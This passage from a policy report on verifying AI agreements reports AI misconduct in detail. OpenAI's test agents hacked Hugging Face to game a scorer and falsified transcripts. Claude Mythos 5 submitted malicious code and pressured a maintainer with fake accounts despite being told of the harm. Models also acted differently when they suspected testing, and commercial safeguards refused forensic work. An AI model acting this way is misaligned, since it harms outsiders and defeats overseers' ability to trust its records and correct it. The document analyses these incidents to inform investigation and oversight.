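A developer or government may also break an agreement by using a model in a forbidden way. If it uses a commercial service, the provider can see the accounts and prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers operations the company disrupted on its own service between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud.

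People can avoid this scrutiny by running a downloaded model themselves. In September 2026, Google reported that suspected members of a hacking group it calls UNC6508 and links to China had run an open-weight model inside cloud systems they had broken into. According to *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026), they used their victims' computing power and reduced outside monitoring. SiliconANGLE describes another case from Google's report, in which an attacker used an exposed access token to start powerful graphics processors at a victim's expense.

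Outsiders may notice when a model is used against them. The victim of a break-in may find unfamiliar model files, network traffic, access records or an unexpectedly large bill. But the intruder may have edited those records, as in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Identifying the model also does little to identify the attacker, because anyone can download an open-weight model.

Use within one organisation is much harder to detect. Suppose a military planning office runs a model with 70 billion parameters on its own computers and processes 100 million tokens a day, roughly 75 million words. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so the daily total is

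2 × 70 × 10^9 × 100 × 10^6 = 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP

One H100 working at 40% of its top speed could do more than twice that in a day. In practice the office would need several chips, because the weights do not fit in one chip's memory and generating text is less efficient than training. A single server with eight H100s would probably be enough. The draft treaty's registration rule starts at twice that number of chips, and satellite images would not show the server.

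When a model only advises its owners, the questions and answers need never leave the building. If the owners published text that the model had written, investigators could try to trace it to a known model, but they would have no text to test if officers read a plan on a screen and then carried it out. Investigators would instead need an informant or records from the computers. Weapons are easier to investigate, since an enemy may recover a crashed drone with the chip and the weights still inside.

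## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools. No human had ordered the break-in, and OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents were responsible. The agents left investigators huge quantities of computer records.

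The responsible company held most of the evidence, and the agents had tampered with some of it. No treaty covered the incident, but anyone enforcing an AI agreement could face the same difficulties.

### The victim's logs

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through software that uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents.

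The company's staff first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, on their own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. They finished in hours what they said would normally take days. An inspectorate that relied on commercial models could face the same refusals during an investigation.

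The log showed what the intruders had done and which credentials they had touched, but not who they were. Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model the attacker had used, and that it could have been either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. Neither was right, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model inside OpenAI, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose usual safeguards OpenAI had switched off for the test. Investigators can only use evidence, however good it is, to choose among explanations they have thought of.

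### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Its account shows that staff had seen parts of the problem well before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that it need not stop |
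| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service; they took it offline and preserved its storage |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked that activity to the break-in and told Hugging Face |
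| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI connected the suspicious activity to the Hugging Face incident partly through stolen credentials, which its staff found while investigating. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and then concluded that the two companies were probably dealing with the same event. Security Affairs' *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected* quotes two people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI realised its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement.

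Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It explained that in early July the leaders in charge of incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

If someone had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its agents had attacked Hugging Face, its managers could have said no and believed it. A sincere denial is therefore weak evidence when an organisation runs tens of thousands of agents at once. A government's denial of a breach by one of its laboratories could be weak evidence for the same reason.

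### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to check its main findings. It also let in three outside researchers: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI.

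They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the design of the test had contributed, a question that OpenAI asked them to add

All other questions were out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, and how well it had investigated. OpenAI also set the date range, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data the researchers reviewed came from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers wanted to quote over 100 excerpts of the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30, so they had to paraphrase the rest.

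They had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board that the agents had set up, with over 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent.

At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers could use these to learn how the attack had worked, but not how many agents had stayed out of it, because the search had selected for participants. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. The researchers concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

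They also checked whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 cannot support a much stronger claim, because even if every message had matched, up to 3% could still have come from agents outside the set, at 95% confidence.

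The transcripts helped settle whether a human had ordered the attack. The agents had been instructed to solve hacking exercises, using one specified method for each. Many of the exercises could not be solved that way, which the designers hadn't intended. The agents looked for ways to cheat and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would mark their work. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task.

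Other things remained uncertain. Most transcripts lacked small parts of an agent's activity, and an unknown number seemed to stop too early. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate them. Some communication took place outside the message board. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the researchers could only guess that some outside process had shut them down.

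### AI systems as investigators

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need around 65 working years to finish all 1,300. The researchers had six days on site, so they used AI agents to do most of the reading. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free computing for this.

Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only spot-check. Wijk and colleagues found that the AI readers often made mistakes, overlooked the most important findings and accepted an agent's own view of what it was doing. The researchers didn't catch the readers lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed. A model that had cooperated with other agents in forbidden activity might also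 protect them when asked to investigate.

The amount of material also made human errors harder to correct. The researchers at first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of some large project. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was an agent's name, usually referring to one of the main organisers.

They thought a competent person with enough time would have done better than the AI readers, but nobody had that much time. Investigators could reduce the risk by using a model from a different developer or having several models read the same transcripts. They could also plant transcripts with known violations and count how many the readers found.

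An AI-assisted search can also miss incidents because it leaves out the transcripts that contain them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while collecting material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

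The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the search. A search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

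### Records that the agents had altered

About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained passages that the agents had falsified. All the examples they found were small experiments and easy to spot. Skilful falsification would be harder to notice, so 7% is a minimum.

The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents were not trying to deceive human investigators. They often discussed the falsification openly in their written reasoning, which made the investigation easier. An agent that expected humans to read its reasoning might be more careful.

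The message board gave the researchers a partial check because it was a separate record on a different system. To hide its part in the attack, an agent would have had to change its own transcript, its messages on the board and the transcripts of agents that had read them. The researchers saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but never saw one succeed. Tamper-evident recording is meant to rule out such changes.

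The researchers also had to trust OpenAI, because they could not search its systems themselves and had to ask its staff for data. OpenAI assured them that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and they noticed no sign that it had.

### How independent was the inquiry?

An obvious criticism is that the inquiry was not really independent. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and the AI models that read it, and could censor the result. It also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made changes in response. A nuclear inspectorate that accepted such terms from a government would have trouble convincing rival governments that its findings were reliable.

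Wijk and colleagues answered part of this criticism in their report. METR had taken no payment apart from the computing credits. They stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and editing, but they stood by their claims and conclusions.

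Their published work supports them to some extent. They reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had knowingly taken part in an attack, and OpenAI twice invited them back with more data after they pointed out gaps. But the limits on scope protected OpenAI more than the removal of passages did. The researchers could not report on whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June, because they had agreed not to examine that question.

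Agreement between the researchers' report and OpenAI's is also weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigations would be, because both used OpenAI's records and OpenAI drew on the researchers' work for its own report. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

### Traces outside the company

More evidence came from researchers who had no agreement with OpenAI and had reviewed earlier activity. They said that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story from 16 September.

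OpenAI had disclosed some of this in August. It wrote that on 13 May an agent had used a Hugging Face user's login token, which was already exposed on the internet, to look for a file. On 26 May other agents used six such tokens to create a repository on the site. OpenAI said it had no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in. The METR and Redwood researchers could not test that claim, because the period OpenAI had set for them began a month later.

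A second group found traces of the July attack itself. On 11 September, three people at the startup Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While investigating, they searched public records of web links and found links containing fragments of code. One set of fragments formed a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to an internal OpenAI service.

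The agents had left almost a million such links on a public link-shortening site. Swarm traces collected links from the time of the attack and, over two weeks, reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code. On 25 September, the group and researchers from several other organisations published *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which includes a redacted copy of the data for others to examine.

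The code alone was not conclusive, since anyone can write the name of an OpenAI service into a program. But Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what it had found in its own investigation. It said that it already had copies of the pieces but had not known about this list of links. The links had been publicly available for more than two months.

These traces were therefore more useful to the public than to Hugging Face. They let outsiders check part of the story without relying on OpenAI's records, and showed that agents had tried to delete evidence of their work. But they covered only what the agents had sent through public websites, and a training run that stayed inside one building would leave no such traces.

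### Running the incident again

Transcripts show what an agent did and the reasons it gave, but those reasons may not have caused its behaviour. Investigators can test this by replay, in which they put the same model back into the same situation, change something it has been told, and see whether it acts differently.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used replay to investigate an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had been taking a hacking test with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had gone beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious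 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) said no real-world harm resulted.

The model had written that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the exercise. If it had attacked because of an honest mistake, then telling it the truth should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in four steps:

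1. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code, and produced a summary of its work so far. Models on long tasks routinely continue from such summaries, because the full record becomes too long for them to process.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet.
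3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access made up the responses of the websites.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack was against the rules and would do harm. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

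These results are strong evidence against the explanation that the model made an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", in which it accepted bad arguments because they allowed it to finish the task. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file that human programmers also keep when they use AI assistants. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they did not have enough information about Mythos 5's training to confirm this.

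In the simplest kind of replay, investigators would change only one fact. AISI's researchers instead added facts in random combinations, so they learned how the amount of contrary information affected the model, but not the effect of each fact. Measuring the effect of one fact can take many runs, because a model does not act the same way every time. Investigators would need nearly 100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack rate from 60% to 40%.

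Replay can also show whether an incident was a fluke. The researchers tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios that resembled the original incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7%, and two models never did.

However, replay shows how a model tends to behave, but it cannot prove what happened on a particular occasion. The original run happened once, with real websites and people responding. A model may also notice that a replay is artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the first experiment because, in 89% of runs in the invented scenarios, it wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their conduct. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models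 behaved better or were just better at recognising a test.

AISI was investigating its own test, and Anthropic was investigating its own model. AISI discussed its findings with Anthropic, and both published on 23 October, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigators would be. They were also giving METR the transcripts for a separate review.

Investigators cannot replay an incident without access to the model. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. Under an AI agreement, the accused party would probably be the only one with the weights. It could hand over a version retrained to behave better, so inspectors would need a hash of the original weights from before the incident.

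## What the cases share, and how far such evidence on AI could be trusted

Anyone investigating a secret AI project would have to work with evidence that is incomplete, late and partly held by the accused. Earlier investigators had the same problem. The table compares twelve of their cases, with times counted from the event unless otherwise stated.

| Case | Trace | What ties it to the act | How long it lasts | Main innocent explanation | Time to a finding | Did the accused accept it? |
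|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb, 1949 | Fission products in air and rain | Mix of isotopes | Weeks for the short-lived ones | Reactor accident | 25 days | No clear answer |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Victims' tissue and whereabouts | Wind on one day | Decades | Contaminated meat | 13 years to the first visit | The next government did |
| Vela flash, 1979 | Double flash | Timing of the two peaks | Under a second, then a recording | Meteoroid debris | Disputed after 47 years | No |
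| Yongbyon, 1992 | Americium in plutonium | Decay since separation | Decades | Old waste mixed in | 11 months from the declaration | No |
| Kalaye Electric, 2003 | Enriched uranium particles | Enrichment needs machines | Years | Second-hand parts | 2 months from sampling | Partly |
| Al Kibar, 2007 | Uranium particles, water pipes | Match with a known reactor | Years | Missiles, water treatment | Under 4 years, 19 to confirm | The next government did |
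| North Korean test, 2013 | Seismic waves, xenon | Wave shapes, isotope ratios | Months for xenon | Earthquake, reactor | Hours, 8 weeks for xenon | Had announced the test |
| Ruthenium cloud, 2017 | Ruthenium in the air | Wind, isotope ratios | Years on filters | Burnt-up satellite | About 2 years | No |
| Lop Nur, 2020 | Faint seismic signal | P waves against S waves | Recording is permanent | Earthquake, chemical blast | No agreed finding | No |
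| Diverted servers, 2025 | Messages, camera footage | Names, dates, serial numbers | Until someone deletes them | Genuine sale | 10 months to charges | One guilty plea |
| Pangu, 2025 | Pattern in the weights | Likeness to Qwen | As long as copies exist | Chance, shared code | No agreed finding | No |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Logs, stolen credentials | Matching records at OpenAI | Until someone deletes them | Unrelated hacker | 9 days | Yes |

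The list flatters investigators, because it contains only events that somebody noticed.

Investigators worked fastest when a strong trace left the accused's territory, as in 1949 and 2013. At Sverdlovsk and Al Kibar, the best evidence stayed inside the country in preserved tissue, soil and people's memories, and outsiders could reach or confirm it only after governments had fallen. Evidence that does get out can be too faint to settle the question, which is why people still argue about the Vela flash and Lop Nur. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents in nine days, but it held the records and was willing to admit what it found.

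No government in these cases fully accepted a finding while the leaders who had denied it were still in power. An AI agreement would need a way to reach decisions without a confession.

### Nothing in a computation identifies it

The people who build a nuclear bomb cannot stop an underground explosion from sending out seismic waves, though a cavity can weaken them. They also cannot change the proportions of isotopes it produces, which physics fixes, so one good air sample can reveal both what happened and when.

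The only comparable physical law for computing is that chips give off heat, and the heat is the same whatever they are calculating. Kimpson's coil could identify training from the current in a supply cable, but inspectors have to be at the cable to use it, and they cannot tell from the current whose model the chips are training or what the model can do.

Computer files don't decay at a known rate, as radioactive material does. Investigators could date the plutonium at Yongbyon from its americium, but they can date a file from a hash only if someone arranged for it in advance. An AI agreement would therefore need rules that create such evidence.

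A copied model is the closest to an exception, because its weights can show which model it came from even if nobody intended them to, much as plutonium can show how long it spent in a reactor. But the weights do not show where the copying took place.

The lack of a natural trace also makes it hard to interpret a search that finds nothing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, lists an "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main difficulties of checking an AI agreement. Inspectors can prove a breach by finding one hidden training run, but they cannot prove that there was none, however many inspections they carry out. A clean result is stronger evidence of compliance when the inspection was more likely to detect a violation. If an outside search would find a hidden cluster 30% of the time and never raised false alarms, finding nothing would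 lower the probability of a violation from 1% to only 0.7%. At a declared site where complete records would expose 95% of violations, finding nothing would lower it from 1% to 0.05%.

### Two alarms, or the same alarm twice

A single alarm with a likelihood ratio of 16 raised the probability of a violation from 1% to about 14% in the example of the hidden training run. Suppose a second alarm of the same quality sounds at the same site. If the two are independent, investigators can multiply the ratios:

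1:99 × 16 × 16 = 256:99

The probability is then 256 ÷ 355, or about 72%. A third independent alarm would bring it to 98%.

The sensors in that example gave an alarm at 80% of sites in violation and at 5% of compliant ones. If they are independent, the second sensor still has only a 5% chance of a false alarm at a compliant site where the first has already given one. That 5% may be far too low, because if one sensor measures heat from the roof and the other measures electricity use, a smelter would set off both. The next table keeps the sensors independent at sites in violation and changes only how often both give a false alarm at the same compliant site.

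| Chance that the second sensor repeats a false alarm | Ratio of the second alarm | Probability of a violation after both |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 16 | 72% |
| 20% | 4 | 39% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 21% |
| 80% | 1 | 14% |

If both alarms come from the same source, such as one set of utility records, the second adds no evidence and the probability stays at 14%.

A single mistake could have undermined much of the evidence on yellow rain and Iraq. Almost all the positive yellow rain results came from one laboratory, and analysts had read the evidence on Iraq with a single assumption in mind. At Al Kibar, by contrast, it is hard to think of an innocent reason why the water pipes and the uranium particles would both point to a reactor.

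A second, independent sensor also protects innocent parties. If the first sensor raises an alarm and the second does not, the probability of a violation falls from 14% to about 3%.

### How independent are the six layers?

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI, and call them "largely independent". Each layer is a set of methods that, fully built, could check an agreement without the other five. It would have to establish four things:

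- that the declared work really took place as described
- that the work obeyed the rules
- that known data centres did no other large jobs
- that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips

A verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest answer to these four questions, because a government that cheats picks the route with the lowest risk of being caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% at hidden ones, a careful government would build a hidden site and face a 30% risk.

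| Layer | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Chips whose design and software the host cannot corrupt |
| Devices that tap the traffic between chips | Vetted devices, secure computers to analyse the data |
| Sensors that measure power and similar signals | Vetted devices, secure computers to analyse the data |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who know of a violation and dare to report it |
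| Interviews with staff | Staff who know of a violation and cannot hide it |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking |

The three technical layers overlap, so the six layers are not fully independent. Traffic taps and power sensors both need secure computers to analyze their data, and inspectors may want to rerun work on the same type of chip that the operator uses. A secret backdoor in that chip could then falsify both the chip's own reports and the rerun. Baker and colleagues suggest having the operator convert its code to run on the inspectors' hardware, which would remove some of that risk. For hidden chips, the technical layers rely on tracking chips from the factory, or on chips and servers that are locked until approved for use. Older chips would not have these locks, and inspectors would first have to find those chips by other means.

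Whistleblowing and interviews also share a weakness, because a government can undermine both by picking a small, loyal team and watching its members closely. Both will also become less effective as AI takes over research work. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, but a later project might need far fewer people who understand what they are building.

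Foreign intelligence is the most independent of the six, since an agency can intercept messages or break into a computer without the host's cooperation or an informant inside. But it is also the hardest for other countries to check.

The layers could therefore amount to about three independent groups: equipment, staff and foreign intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer catches half of all violations. Six independent layers would miss one violation in 64. If the layers in each group always succeeded or failed together, they would miss one in eight. If the violations took place on hidden chips that the equipment never touched, only staff and intelligence could catch them, and they would miss one in four.

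Overlap between the layers can also make cheating easier to detect. A government that wanted to defeat the chips' security features would need engineers to find or plant a flaw, and any of them could inform on it. A person with chipmaking experience told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know of a change to an existing design, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. The layers based on staff could therefore catch an attack on the technical ones. Baker and colleagues expect that it will remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress.

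Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as one of 15 supplements to their six layers. They consider these supplements too limited or too easy to evade, though evading them may expose a violator in other ways. The six layers are also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 H100s would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, so a violator could break that limit with a project well below the size the layers are designed to catch.

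### Thirteen years and 3.6 months

Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk 13 years after the deaths, and its finding was still useful because anthrax had not changed in the meantime. AI changes much faster. One measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for METR, estimated that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026.

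The growth during a delay of t months is 2<sup>t ÷ 3.6</sup>. The table applies this to delays in earlier cases.

| Delay | What took that long | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | OpenAI identified its own agents | 1.06 times |
| 25 days | Truman announced the Soviet bomb | 1.2 times |
| 55 days | Xenon from North Korea reached a station in Japan | 1.4 times |
| 10 months | Prosecutors brought charges over the diverted servers | 7 times |
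| 44 months | The IAEA called Al Kibar "very likely" a reactor | 4,800 times |

The formula gives 43 doublings over thirteen years, which is a reason to distrust it over that long a period. Nobody knows whether the trend will last even 44 months, and a hidden project with few chips might not keep up with it. The formula is easier to trust over ten months. If the trend continued that long, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 185 hours, more than a month of full-time work. Investigators who took as long as the prosecutors did would be examining a model several generations older than the violator's latest.

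### Does late discovery still deter?

A government that expects to be found out eventually may decide not to cheat, even if discovery would take years. The argument needs two conditions. The others must still be able to punish the violator by then, and they must be willing to. As a rough formula, cheating does not pay if

p × s × penalty > gain

where p is the chance of eventual discovery and s is the chance that others can and will still impose the penalty at that point. Take a penalty three times as large as the gain and a 90% chance of discovery. Then s has to be above 37%.

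The usual reply is that a lead in AI may be decisive by the time anyone discovers it. A government with much better AI than its rivals might be able to withstand their sanctions, and s would fall towards zero. The reply is stronger if a hidden model can help build its successor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives it some support. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research.

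AI progress can speed up without entering an explosive feedback loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but called such a loop "far from inevitable". Progress has already doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, which counts against the view that such a shortage would stop it at once, though a shortage could still stop it later. A hidden project would probably run short before a public one, since every extra chip makes it easier to find. A violator with 12,000 smuggled chips may therefore gain less from cheating than people who fear a decisive lead expect, unless it has also found better methods that need few experiments.

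Daley considers whether the leading country would sign an AI agreement at all. Each side gains from early warning of what the other is doing if both expect a lead to be temporary, but monitoring only helps the rival if the leader expects to win outright. He also argues that finding a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning."

The willingness to punish is a separate weakness, because penalties have varied too much for a government to predict what it would suffer for a violation. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, in order to protect the process. The cases partly support this. North Korea lost about $250,000 a year in technical aid, and Russia lost nothing over the ruthenium. But the US government repeated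 its yellow rain accusation after its own investigators had undermined it, and Israel attacked Iran a day after the IAEA's Board found a breach.

The prospect of late discovery thus deters individuals more than it deters states. A company director or a broker can still go to prison years later. Against a government betting on a decisive lead, an agreement would need to catch a large training run while it is still going on. Baker and colleagues point out that checking more often brings detection forward at a roughly proportional cost, until the diplomacy takes longer than the checking. In 1993 the IAEA took 51 days to go from requesting a special inspection to finding North Korea in breach, and its inspectors never got in. A 90-day training run that started on the day of the request would have been more than half finished by then.

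### Who may demand an inspection

Treaties differ in how hard they make it to start an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes against it within 12 hours. The test-ban treaty has the opposite default, so 30 of the 51 members of its council would have to vote in favour. The chemical convention's rule protects an accuser with few allies, but no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

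Nuclear inspectors start more of their own inquiries. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how they receive voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, compare these with their own limited information, and then investigate suspect sites. Such investigations are much more common in countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that makes these visits politically easier. Routine visits may happen because they don't involve accusing anyone.

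In the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, the council that approves challenge inspections at first has only two members, the United States and China. If approval required both votes, either country could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention's default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, would be safer, though a government could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

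### What an inspection gives away

Governments sometimes refuse inspectors for reasons other than guilt. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring has to make a country's weapons visible enough to show that it is complying, but not so visible that its security suffers. Often no arrangement does both, and they consider this the main reason rivals seldom limit their weapons. If Khrushchev feared that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness, his case fits the theory well.

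The trade-off depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares missiles in silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from outside. A fermenter may hold beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and an inspector who checks inside also sees a company's secrets. AI falls somewhere between the two. A large data centre is about as easy to find as a silo, but one cluster may serve customers, scientists, spies and the army.

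An inspector checking that a training run stayed below a limit might want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. Daley notes that the answers would also show how fast a country could mobilise its computing in a crisis, and where its bottlenecks are.

Better analysis could let inspectors learn more from less data, but Daley argues that it also makes the data more revealing. A series of harmless-looking totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records could show how reliable a country's computers are. The host also has to worry about what a rival's future AI will extract from data the rival has stored. It therefore hands over less, which leaves the inspectors more uncertain. Politicians who dislike the agreement can then demand more access, which increases the host's fear of spying.

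This loop is plausible, but it is tighter for some methods than for others. With hashed traffic records, the readable data never leaves the operator's building, and a yes-or-no answer about compliance carries only one bit. Even one such answer a day from each of 100 sites would total less than 5 kilobytes a year, far too little to carry a model's weights. Totals and timings reveal more. Daley would require each monitoring method to be "filterable", meaning that the host can check what the inspectors have collected, kept and passed on. He says researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow tasks, but not for a whole system facing a hostile state.

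Even a willing host may withhold much of the evidence, as a recent case shows. Anthropic invited METR to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but kept the right to remove non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A rival government would have little reason to accept findings it could not check against the evidence.

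Testing the methods together before anyone negotiates would at least show what information each one leaks. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test-ban monitoring network. Daley thinks AI needs a similar effort with much shorter cycles.

### Who decides when the evidence is uncertain

The test-ban organisation leaves each government to judge an event for itself. At the IAEA, the Board decides, and it split 17 to 6 over Syria.

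Investigators of chemical weapons have gone furthest in naming those responsible. During the Syrian war, a fact-finding mission from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could establish whether someone had used a banned chemical, but not who had used it. A joint body with the United Nations did name culprits until Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of which had a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name culprits itself.

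Its new team asked whether there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that a particular party was responsible, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. In April 2020 it reported that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. Its evidence included impurities in the sarin that matched those expected from ingredients in Syria's own stockpile. The team also considered whether somebody had staged the attacks. Syria rejected the finding, and a year later the members suspended its voting rights.

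An AI agreement could likewise have one team establish whether a forbidden run took place and another work out whether a company, its cloud provider or its government was responsible. Impurities in sarin help investigators determine responsibility, but AI offers little comparable evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest relying on reporting duties instead. A government that promptly reports a company's violation probably did not order it, while one that must have known and stayed silent is probably complicit.

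No single standard of proof suits every response. Let F be the harm of acting against an innocent party and M the harm of letting a real violation pass. Acting is the better choice if the probability of a violation is above

F ÷ (F + M)

The table uses invented values.

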